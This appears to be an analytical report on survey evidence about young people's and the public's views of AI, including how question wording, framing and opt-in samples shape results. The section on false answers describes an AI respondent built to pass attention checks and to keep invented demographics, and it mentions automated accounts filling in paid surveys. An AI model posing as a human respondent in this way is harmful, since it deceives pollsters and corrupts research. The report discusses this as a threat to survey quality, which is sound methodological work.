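Young people in Tokyo, Athens and Chicago can use much the same chatbots. If something about the technology were enough to cause the worry, it should appear wherever young people know AI well. In spring 2025 Pew put its balance question to adults in 25 countries, interviewing 28,333 people outside the United States. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, found statistically significant age gaps in 19 of the countries, and in every one of them people aged 50 and over were more concerned than those aged 18 to 34. Ten of the 19 show the range:

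| Country | More concerned than excited, 18–34 (%) | More concerned than excited, 50 and over (%) | Gap | Heard a lot about AI, 18–34 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 | 54 | 7 | 60 |
| Australia | 42 | 57 | 15 | 61 |
| Canada | 36 | 51 | 15 | 54 |
| Italy | 34 | 58 | 24 | 63 |
| Brazil | 32 | 60 | 28 | 34 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 46 | 15 | 56 |
| France | 25 | 42 | 17 | 73 |
| Germany | 20 | 35 | 15 | 72 |
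| Greece | 18 | 59 | 41 | 68 |
| Japan | 14 | 38 | 24 | 77 |

The share of young Americans who were worried was the highest of any young group in the 19 countries, and nearly twice the median of 25%. Older Americans did not stand out in the same way, since people over 50 in Brazil, Greece, Italy and Australia were all more worried than those in the United States. The gap between young and old was smallest in the United States.

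Awareness of AI doesn't explain the difference. Young people in Japan, France, Germany and Greece were more likely than young Americans to have heard a lot about AI, and far less likely to be mainly concerned about it. Distrust of government doesn't explain it either, at least on its own. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, half the American figure and the lowest share in the survey, yet young Greeks were among the least worried in the survey.

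The interview method may explain part of the gap. Pew conducted nearly all the foreign interviews by telephone or face to face, whereas its American panel answers mostly online, and people may be more willing to admit worry online than to an interviewer. Australia, the other country where Pew used an online panel, had the second most worried young adults. But the interview method can't be the main reason for the age pattern, since Australians aged 18 to 34 were still 15 points less concerned than those over 50. CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives, reports a similar but weaker pattern in a European panel whose members fill in questionnaires by themselves, with younger members somewhat more optimistic about technological change than older ones.

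Frequent use of AI might make young Europeans less worried about it. University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey from spring 2025 in which 48% of British people who didn't use generative AI saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 21% of users. In Hungary, the shares were 29% and 16%. Use may reduce fear, or fearful people may avoid using AI. Either way, young Americans don't fit the pattern well, because they use AI heavily and are increasingly worried about it.

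### Fear for jobs without hostility to AI

On jobs, the age pattern in Europe can be reversed. The Next Web reports that a European Commission survey of 18 member states in spring 2026 found moderate fear of losing work to AI, with the highest levels among younger, poorer and less-educated respondents. Politis' *AI Use Grows in Cyprus, 57% of Consumers on Board* reports that 60% of people across the EU said in the Commission's March 2026 consumer survey that they were not afraid of losing their job to AI. *AI adoption and employment prospects* (Dias da Silva and Weißler, 2025) likewise found from an ECB survey that some workers were afraid but most weren't.

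These results can't be compared directly with the 73% of young Americans who expect fewer jobs, because someone can think that AI will shrink total employment and still feel safe in their own job. The results do show that young Europeans can be the most anxious age group about work, while Pew's figures from a year earlier suggest that they are less concerned than older people about AI as a whole.

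The most detailed evidence of this combination comes from Britain. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports April 2026 surveys of 2,000 members of the public, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 and 1,000 university students. The economic impact of job losses caused by AI worried 69% of the public, 69% of the young people and 68% of the students. In each group, 55% to 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment.

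Yet the students were much more positive about AI than the public was. Among students, 43% agreed that AI is positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public, and 47% thought it positive for the UK, compared with 28%. But students were also more likely than the public to think AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34% against 22%), and 63% thought it at least fairly likely that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. So worry about jobs doesn't by itself produce a negative view of AI among students.

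Students are not typical of all young people, and a third of them thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, about twice the share of the public who thought so. But Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* reports that 30% of students in the same research would choose a different degree given the growth of AI.

Times Higher Education reports that 45% of graduate workers in Britain are concerned about their own role, compared with 34% of those who went to work after school. The Commission's survey found the opposite in the EU, where less-educated people were more afraid. Together, the surveys give little support to the idea that people judge the danger simply by the tasks in their job. If they did, graduates should be more worried in both places, because office work is more exposed to generative AI than most manual work.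 Less-educated workers may have smaller savings and fewer alternatives, so even a small risk may frighten them more.

China offers another comparison, because people there mostly use home-grown models and live in a very different economy. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the countries most optimistic about AI. This finding covers the Chinese public as a whole, so it doesn't show whether young people there are more hopeful than their parents. It does suggest that rapid adoption of AI can go along with widespread optimism.

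Comparisons over time also suggest that the technology isn't the only cause. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes across 32 countries have changed little since a sudden shift between the company's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived. That shift coincides with the first rise in American concern, which affected every age group and could well be a reaction to the technology itself. The second rise, among Americans under 30 since 2024, has no obvious counterpart in the international totals. A flat total can hide a change among the young, as it did in the United States, and most of the comparisons by age come from 2025, so young people elsewhere may have become more worried since then. But in 2025 young Japanese and young Greeks had heard more about AI than young Americans had, and were less than half as likely to be mainly concerned, so something about living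 in the United States must be part of what worries young Americans.

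## How much do the answers depend on the question and the sample?

Polls tend to find Americans more negative than positive about AI however the question is worded, but the wording has a large effect on how negative they look. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 for Our World in Data. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the share of adults with a positive view ranged from 9% to 42%.

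### Five surveys, one direction

Roser used only surveys with random samples. Four of them questioned members of standing online panels: Pew's June survey, which included the balance question; Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026); *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center; and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). For another, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers.

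| Survey | What people had to judge | Negative (%) | In between (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55 | – | 34 |
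| ABC News, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57 | – | 42 |

Any one of these questions could have skewed its own result. For example, people may find it easier to admit to concern than to excitement, and a question about harm may bring harms to mind. But the five questions differ in wording, time span and answer options, so no single choice of words can explain why they all came out the same way. Chance can't explain it either. The narrowest lead is 15 points, in the ABC News poll, which has a margin of error of 2 points. The margin on a lead is about twice the margin on a single share, because a sample with too many people from one side usually has too few from the other. That makes it about 4 points here, far less than the lead.

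The agreement doesn't settle how negative Americans are. Negative views outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's figures, but by about four to three in those from ABC News. The five surveys could also share an error, since all of them miss people who never answer pollsters, and all ask about "AI" in general, which respondents may interpret differently.

The comparison covers all adults, but young adults were more negative than the public as a whole in most of the surveys. The negative share among 18- to 29-year-olds was 55% in Pew's survey, 47% in both Gallup's and Annenberg's, and 65% in the ABC News poll. Pew's figure is 3 points above its national figure, and the others are each 8 points above theirs. Annenberg surveyed only 213 people in this age group, which gives a margin of error of nearly 9 points after weighting, so its survey alone couldn't establish the difference.

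Young adults don't stand out on every question. When Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were about AI, 78% of Gen Z adults were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 80% of all adults.

The wording of a question affects how negative young people appear in any one year more than it affects the trend. In Gallup's polls, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who see more harm than good in AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Pew's balance question shows a 16-point rise over about the same period. Any exaggeration built into a question stays constant from one year to the next, so it mostly cancels out of the trend.

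### Statements to agree with

When a poll's wording, order or answer options change the answers while the subject stays the same, pollsters call it a framing effect. The agree-or-disagree format is a well-known source of such effects. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) explains that people tend to give a positive answer when they have no opinion or find a question confusing. This tendency, called acquiescence, inflates agreement with whatever statement the pollster chose.

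In December 2025, Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, asked 1,800 registered voters whether they agreed with statements about AI (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Of these voters, 69% agreed that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities". Three months later, 70% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll expected a decrease in job opportunities when they could also choose an increase or not much difference. Similarly, 63% of Tech Oversight's voters agreed that AI will expose young people to harmful content online, while 61% of Annenberg's respondents, who answered on a scale from very positive to very negative, expected AI to be bad for children's safety online.

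So there is no sign that the one-sided statements inflated the results by much. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and expectations about jobs were changing fast (only 56% had expected a decrease in jobs in April 2025). But acquiescence is plausibly weak here, since most Americans already have an opinion on AI and jobs. It should matter more for statements people have never thought about, and for respondents who aren't reading the questions.

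### What the question says about AI

Pollsters often describe a subject before asking about it, and the description can affect the answers. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from it, while 41% expected more harm. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults without that description. It estimated that 48% expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good.

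Rethink Priorities suggests that describing AI as computers that think for themselves made people imagine something hostile. Its own poll also offered more answer options ranging from good to harm than Monmouth's did, so people who leaned slightly towards good didn't have to say the two were equal. The comparison can't separate the effects of the wording and the options, but it shows that two competent polls, about three months apart, can disagree on whether more people expect good or harm.

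The same survey asked about a pause on some kinds of AI research, which a group of technology leaders had just called for in an open letter. YouGov, a polling firm that surveys volunteers online, had already asked about the pause using three different wordings, and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. One wording mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. With this more neutral wording, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

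At least part of the drop must come from something other than the opposing view, such as the answer options or the different pool of volunteers. One of YouGov's three versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause. In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

Naming a particular harm can also produce more concern than asking about harm in general. In YouGov's poll that spring, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and 28% worried a fair amount or more. Extinction would be one of those negative effects, so on a strict reading the second figure should be at least as high as the first. But people evidently answer a question about a named disaster according to how bad it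 would be, and a question about daily worry according to how often they think about it.

### Room for doubt

Offering "not sure" as an answer lets people without an opinion say so, and it lowers the other percentages. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mix, while 13% weren't sure. Excluding those who weren't sure raises the negative share to 46%.

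The share of people without an opinion can also change over time, which distorts trends. In April 2025, 44% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 38% thought it would do more good than harm, and 18% gave no opinion. By March 2026 the shares were 55%, 34% and 11%. The harm figure rose 11 points, partly because more people had formed an opinion. Among people with an opinion, it rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%.

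In the ABC News poll, 99% of respondents picked a side, while 43% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure or expected an equal impact. The negative share was 18 points higher in the ABC News poll than in Annenberg's, and the positive share was 24 points higher. If both groups held the same views, people without a clear view may lean slightly towards AI when a pollster pushes them to choose. This is only a rough estimate, because one question asks about society and the other about the country in the next ten years.

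### "AI" or one use of it

Annenberg also asked about AI's likely impact on 13 separate areas, seven of them in February and March and the other six in June and July. Answers varied far more between areas than between any two wordings of the general question. Six of the areas show the range:

| Area | All adults: positive / negative (%) | Ages 18–29: positive / negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57 / 16 | 43 / 25 |
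| Effectiveness of government services | 24 / 31 | 20 / 36 |
| Education and skills | 29 / 40 | 21 / 51 |
| Creative arts | 22 / 43 | 14 / 53 |
| Employment and jobs | 12 / 58 | 6 / 69 |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6 / 69 | 6 / 72 |

A poll would find people hopeful about AI if it asked only about medical research, and frightened if it asked only about privacy. Across the 13 areas, the positive share minus the negative share averages −26. The same difference on the general question was −25 in the spring and −21 in the summer. People may be roughly averaging their views of different areas when they judge "AI", although the match depends on which areas Annenberg listed.

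Young adults were more negative than the public as a whole in all 13 areas. The same two hundred or so young people answered many of the questions, so these results are not 13 separate confirmations. But the consistency makes it unlikely that their worry comes from a single issue such as jobs.

People rate AI less negatively when asked about their own lives than when asked about society. In the ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, while a clear majority thought it was bad for society. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that 40% of Americans saw AI that generates text or images as very or extremely risky for society, and 23% saw it as that risky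 for themselves.

Naming a familiar product may soften answers too. In December 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. They split 41% to 40%, whereas five months earlier "good" had led by 20 points. This result doesn't fit the pattern in Roser's five surveys, most likely because people were judging a chatbot many of them use. Opinion in the second half of 2025 may also have been milder than in 2026.

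### The order of questions

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, describes a 1997 experiment in which Gallup asked Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the sample was asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. When each man came first, 50% called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest, a gap of 18 points. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, a gap of 3 points, apparently because people adjusted their second answer to be consistent with their first.

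Polls about AI contain similar pairs. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how excited they were about AI directly before asking how concerned they were. People who have just said they are not very excited may feel that they should say they are concerned to be consistent. Measuring this effect would require a second version of the poll with the two questions reversed. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos randomly rotate some phrases within questions, as Pew does with its answer options, but this does not remove the effect of earlier questions.

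### What does concern about human survival mean?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans said in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but people could give this answer while believing little more than that.

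Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can be very concerned without contradicting themselves, because the outcome would be so bad. Rethink Priorities points out that people might answer a question about concern based on how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. The words "could" and "potentially" make it even easier to say yes. "Somewhat concerned" is probably the natural answer for a person who has heard the warnings, can't rule them out and rarely thinks about them.

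Other polls from 2026 asked about stronger views and got much lower numbers. In an ABC News poll in October, 33% of adults said the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction because of AI likely, while 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Public opinion did not swing by 40 points between September and October, so most of the difference between 73% and 33% must come from people who are concerned about a risk they don't consider high.

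Two polls about AI in general, taken little more than a week apart, also suggest that "somewhat concerned" is a weak answer. In March, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, including 38% who chose "very". YouGov (2026) then gave people a list of words for their feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 47% ticked "concerned", fewer than ticked "cautious" (54%). People skip items on long lists, so the 47% may be too low, but it is much closer to the 38% who were very concerned than to the combined 80%.

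Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In spring 2023, 44% of YouGov's respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction at some point. When Rethink Priorities set a limit of 50 years, 22% thought it at least moderately likely, and with a limit of 10 years only 9% did. These percentages have probably risen in the more than three years since, but a headline that leaves out the time limit would be just as misleading today.

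The kind of threat people have in mind is also unclear. In September, Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said AI agents acting by themselves. Many of the 73% may therefore be thinking of AI-assisted weapons or terrorism rather than machines that escape control.

People seem more likely to say they worry about AI ending humanity than about an unnamed technology doing so. YouGov asked in 2026 how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about AI doing so. Since AI is a technology, concern about "a technology" should be at least as common. The difference may be partly because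 liberals aren't the same group as Democrats and the questions were asked months apart, but a specific threat is probably also easier to picture than a vague one.

YouGov's figures on AI are more useful as a trend. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The liberal share has since risen by 19 points, while the conservative share has barely changed. Ambiguous wording alone seems unlikely to explain that difference.

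### False answers in polls of the young

In December 2023 a poll by The Economist and YouGov reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth", a figure that was almost certainly wrong. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts that The Economist called the poll "alarming reading" and that the result made international news.

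In January 2024, Pew Research Center put five of the poll's questions to its own randomly recruited panel of adults, using the same wording and format. It surveyed 5,140 people, and 3% of those under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, the same share as in every other age group. The opt-in poll had also found more opposition to abortion among young adults, with 48% saying it should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey. In three other surveys with random samples, 26% to 28% of young people had opposed abortion.

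Pew attributes the difference to "bogus respondents", people who sign up for paid surveys and click through them as fast as possible. In an experiment in February 2022, it asked people in an opt-in sample whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no Americans have. Among respondents who gave their age as under 30, 12% said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else.

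In another study, Pew asked three opt-in samples and three random samples 16 yes-or-no questions on subjects from smoking to receiving workers' compensation. Young and Hispanic respondents in the opt-in samples were significantly more likely than others to answer "yes" to ten or more, which implies combinations of traits that almost nobody has. Very few people of any age in the random samples answered "yes" that often.

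None of this shows that young people are careless. Pew suspects that bogus respondents of unknown age claim to be young or Hispanic so that they qualify for a survey and earn the reward. Their false answers are then counted in the results for young people, where a poll usually has few genuine respondents to outweigh them.

A simple model shows why rare opinions suffer most. If a share b of respondents answer falsely, and each of them picks a given answer with probability q, then

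measured share = (1 − b) × true share + b × q

The abortion result gives a rough idea of b. Even if every false respondent chose the anti-abortion answer (q = 1), false respondents would have to make up 32% of the sample to turn 23% into 48%. Sampling error and other differences between the two surveys could explain part of that gap, but suppose that a third of the supposed young adults answer at random between two options. An opinion that 3% really hold would then appear to have 19% support, close to the Holocaust result, while one that 55% hold would appear to have 53%.

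Opt-in polls can therefore be badly wrong about how many young people believe a conspiracy theory and still roughly right about whether most of them worry about AI. They become less accurate about worry if the false answers mostly go in one direction. Bogus respondents tend to choose positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", and if the third of respondents who are bogus in this example always agreed with a statement about the dangers of AI, 55% would become 70%. The agree-or-disagree format distorts the results far more in such a sample than it seems to have done among Tech Oversight's voters.

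For adults as a whole, opt-in polls on AI give results similar to those of other polls. YouGov's opt-in poll (2026) found in March that 47% expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative and 16% expected them to be mostly or entirely positive. Pew had found 40% and 16% the month before. Courtney Kennedy, who directs Pew's work on survey methods, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) that the two kinds of poll may agree on such questions, but that opt-in polls have produced erroneous data for young adults and for rare behaviour.

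AI programs have made false answers easier to produce since Pew's study. In Kennedy's example, a person running five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at a dollar per survey, makes $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel can join only by invitation, has only one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each. A member could still have a chatbot fill in the answers, but would earn only about $22 a month. Kennedy has an interest in this conclusion because she works for an organisation that relies on random samples, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

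Many opt-in pollsters use attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, to catch people who aren't reading, but a language model can follow these instructions. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It could also keep its answers consistent with an invented age and education, so it would avoid the implausible combinations that exposed bogus respondents in Pew's studies.

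Nobody has shown how many answers in published polls about AI come from AI programs, or which way those answers skew the results. Kennedy notes that when researchers use AI to predict survey answers, the predictions tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement within them. If programs that pose as young people do the same, they might exaggerate the views young people are already known for, which now include worry about AI.

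### Checking a headline

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote about a Politico poll for the news site Futurism. Two days earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had covered what was probably the same poll, and reported that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Being terrified and seeing a moderate risk are very different things. A few checks will catch most problems of this kind in headlines about young people and AI:

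- Find the exact question and its answer options. If nobody could choose "terrified", nobody told the pollster they were.
- Look for the share who gave the strongest answer, such as "very concerned", before relying on a total that includes "somewhat".
- Find out how many young people answered and how old they were. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a think tank that works on AI policy, covers 1,007 likely voters with a stated margin of 4.2 points. Only 215 were aged 18 to 34, and even a perfect random sample of that size would have a margin of 6.7 points.
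- Check how the pollster recruited them. If anyone could sign up, a startling opinion held by a small minority of the young needs confirmation from a random sample.
- For a trend, make sure that both figures come from the same question, and see whether the share with no opinion changed.
- See who paid for the poll, and whether they published all the questions in the order people answered them.

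## What does the gap between worry and hope mean?

In early 2026, 42% of Gen Z Americans agreed that AI made them anxious, and 18% agreed that it made them hopeful. A year earlier, the shares were 41% and 27%. The gap between worry and hope grew by 10 points, 9 of them from a fall in hope. The gap can therefore grow even when worry barely changes. The hopeful and the worried may also be the same people, since many Americans expect both great benefits and serious harm from AI.

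### Less hope and more anger

These figures come from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), which reports an online survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29. Gallup conducted the survey with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures between 24 February and 4 March. Of the respondents, 877 were adult members of Gallup's probability panel, and Gallup reached the other 695, aged 14 to 18, through adults on the panel.

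Respondents rated five statements beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me ...", each ending with a different feeling, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table counts those who agreed or strongly agreed. The 2025 figures are from Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28.

| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) | Daily users, 2026 (%) | Never use AI, 2026 (%) |
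|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | not asked | 49 | 69 | 28 |
| Anxious | 41 | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 59 |
| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 2 |

Curiosity was the most common feeling in 2026, but nobody knows whether it has risen or fallen, because Gallup didn't ask about it the year before.

The 2026 sample has a margin of error of 3.6 points. If weighting reduced the 2025 sample's precision by as much, its margin was about 2.4 points, and the margin for a change between the two years is about 4.3. The falls in excitement and hope and the rise in anger are all at least twice that margin. The true change in anxiety could be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 5, so "steady" is a fair description.

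Frequent users feel better about AI than others do, but they have also lost enthusiasm. Among people who use AI daily, excitement fell by 18 points in a year and hope by 11, while anxiety and anger stayed about the same. The overall increase in anger must therefore have come from less frequent users and non-users. If the share of daily users who were angry was also 18% in 2025, anger among everyone else rose from about 23% to about 35%. Gallup concludes that negative sentiment is rising "even among frequent users". Its results for daily users don't support this, although weekly users may have become angrier.

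A change in who uses AI can't explain the loss of hope. Daily users rose from 19% of Gen Z in 2025 to 22% in 2026, which should have raised the hopeful share slightly.

Anger, unlike anxiety, usually has a target. *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people made optimistic ones. More anger about AI may therefore reflect blame more than a belief that the danger has grown. Gallup didn't ask whom young people were angry with, but companies are an obvious candidate. Semafor reports that only 27% of American adults trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (September 2026) reported that 73% thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

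### When one feeling has to win

Gallup's items let respondents report any combination of feelings, whereas the answer to Pew's balance question depends on the difference between concern and excitement. Someone whose concern and excitement are both 5 out of 10 would answer "equally concerned and excited". If their excitement then dropped to 3, their answer would become "more concerned than excited", although their concern hadn't changed.

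So the 8-point rise in Pew's figure for under-30s between June 2025 and June 2026 could have happened without anyone becoming more worried. Gallup's results make this a serious possibility but don't prove it, because Gallup's sample includes teenagers and being anxious isn't the same as being concerned.

Gallup also worked out in 2025 how the feelings combined within individuals:

| Feelings about AI, Gen Z, 2025 | Share (%) |
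|---|---|
| Only excited or hopeful | 26 |
| Only anxious or angry | 30 |
| At least one of each | 17 |
| None of the four | 27 |

In total, 43% of young people felt excited or hopeful about AI, and 47% felt anxious or angry. If the two were unrelated, about 20% (0.43 × 0.47) would have felt both, which is close to the actual 17%. Those who felt excited or hopeful were only somewhat less likely to be anxious or angry than the rest (40% compared with 53%).

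People with mixed feelings and people with none would both have reason to answer "equally" when asked whether they are more concerned or excited about AI. Together they made up 44% of Gallup's sample, close to the 39% of under-30s who chose that answer in Pew's June 2025 survey. But 47% in the Pew survey were more concerned than excited, compared with 30% in Gallup's who had only negative feelings. "Concerned" is probably a milder word than "anxious" or "angry", so people who are neither anxious nor angry can still be concerned.

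### Three ways to count the middle

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. As Roser notes, many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one. How worried the country looks depends on where those people go:

| The 37% in the middle count as | Worried (%) | Hopeful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 89 | 9 |
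| Hopeful | 52 | 46 |
| Neither | 52 | 9 |

All three rows are arithmetically correct. The first supports a headline that nine in ten Americans are at least as concerned as excited, and the second supports one that nearly half are at least as excited as concerned. Worry leads hope by 80 points in the first row and 6 in the second. It leads in every row because a majority of Americans are more concerned than excited.

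The third row is the safest, since the middle group includes people who feel strong worry and strong hope as well as people who feel little of either. Dropping that group and recalculating the percentages is worse, because the result, 85% worried and 15% hopeful, describes only the people who took a side.

The undecided group was even larger in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, where 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, 11% said a positive one, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. The "new high" in the headline was a rise from 36% a month earlier. Chance could easily produce a rise that small in a poll with 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. The question was also about AI's effect on society, not about anxiety.

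A question with no middle option can divide young people sharply. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, had people choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks, or say they weren't sure. Of those aged 18 to 24, 60% chose the risks, while 57% of those aged 25 to 34 chose the benefits. Neighbouring age groups seldom differ this much, and small samples may have exaggerated the contrast, though people in their early twenties do have more at stake in the market for first jobs.

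### Worse for society than for me

Gottfried and colleagues give the full results by age for Pew's February 2026 questions about AI's effect on society and on respondents themselves over the next 20 years:

| Age | Society: negative (%) | Society: positive (%) | Themselves: negative (%) | Themselves: positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 37 | 20 |
| 30–49 | 39 | 17 | 30 | 26 |
| 50–64 | 38 | 18 | 28 | 24 |
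| 65 and over | 35 | 15 | 28 | 17 |

Every age group expected AI to be better for them personally than for society. Among under-30s, negative answers exceeded positive ones by 34 points for society and by 17 points for themselves. This 17-point gap is about as large among people aged 30 to 64, so it isn't unique to the young.

At least 11% of under-30s must expect AI to harm society but not themselves (48 minus 37). These views are compatible, since someone can expect AI to flood politics with fake videos, or to put other people out of work, and still expect to manage. Expecting to escape the harm could also be wishful thinking. The psychologist Neil Weinstein (1980) found in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* that students on average thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes, so some of them must have been wrong.

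Some people expect AI to have little effect on their own lives. In an earlier YouGov poll, among people who used AI tools less than weekly or not at all, 50% expected a negative effect on society and 19% a positive one. For their own lives, both figures were lower, at 36% and 13%. Weekly users expected more benefit for themselves (62%) than for society (56%). In a Fox News poll of voters (Balara, 2026), 42% said AI hurts the national economy and 27% said it helps, while the figures for their own lives were 30% and 26%. There too, the personal figures were better mostly because fewer people saw harm.

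### Using what you expect to do harm

In the February survey, no age group was more pessimistic about AI's effects than under-30s, yet 66% of them used chatbots, up from 55% in 2024 (when the question was slightly different). Among people in their thirties and forties, 61% used chatbots.

The users and the pessimists are partly different people, so this is less paradoxical than it looks. If every non-user under 30 expected AI to harm society, they would account for 34 of the 48 percentage points, so at least 14% of under-30s, or about one in five users, must both use chatbots and expect harm. The true overlap is larger, since some non-users are surely not pessimists. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of adults of all ages, found that even among daily users, 48% were worried about AI.

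Expectations also vary with how often people use AI. In March, YouGov found that 39% of regular users expected it to have positive effects on society and 26% expected negative ones. Among occasional users, 14% expected positive effects and 51% negative, which put them closer to people who had never tried AI. Only 31% of under-30s use chatbots daily, so about half of the young users Pew counted use them less often, and pessimism is probably most common in that group.

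Some people use AI and still expect it to do harm, possibly because they get the benefit themselves while everyone shares the damage. A student who stops using ChatGPT loses the time it saves but does little to slow the spread of AI, just as a commuter who gives up driving does little to clean the air. The gap between what people expect for society and what they expect for themselves fits this explanation. But the explanation can't cover everyone, because 37% of under-30s expect AI to be bad for them personally.

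Some young people may see a benefit from AI now and a harm later. In the Gallup survey, 56% of Gen Z agreed that AI tools can help them work faster, and 80% thought AI designed to complete tasks faster was very or somewhat likely to make learning more difficult in the future. At least 36% must therefore hold both views. This is the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, because it shows a large overlap within one sample. It would be stronger if Gallup had asked whether these people felt they were trading their own future learning for speed now.

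Others may feel they have no choice. Of the schoolchildren in the survey, 52% thought they would need to know how to use AI in higher education, up from 47% in 2025. Among young workers, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits and 15% thought the opposite, yet Gottfried and colleagues report that 41% of employed under-30s use chatbots for work. But obligation can't explain why a third of under-30s use chatbots for fun, or why a fifth use them for emotional support.

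People can also use a tool without trusting it much. In March, 51% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll said they used AI for research, while 21% said they trusted its information most of the time. People who check a chatbot's answers can find it useful and still think society will be worse off if many people rely on answers they haven't checked.

Finally, Pew's question about use covered chatbots, while its question about impact covered "AI", which also includes weapons, surveillance and software that sorts job applications. Young adults are much less negative about chatbots than about AI in general. About as many think chatbots help their creativity as think chatbots hurt it, but more than three times as many expect AI to harm society as expect it to help.

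### Dread, risk and benefit

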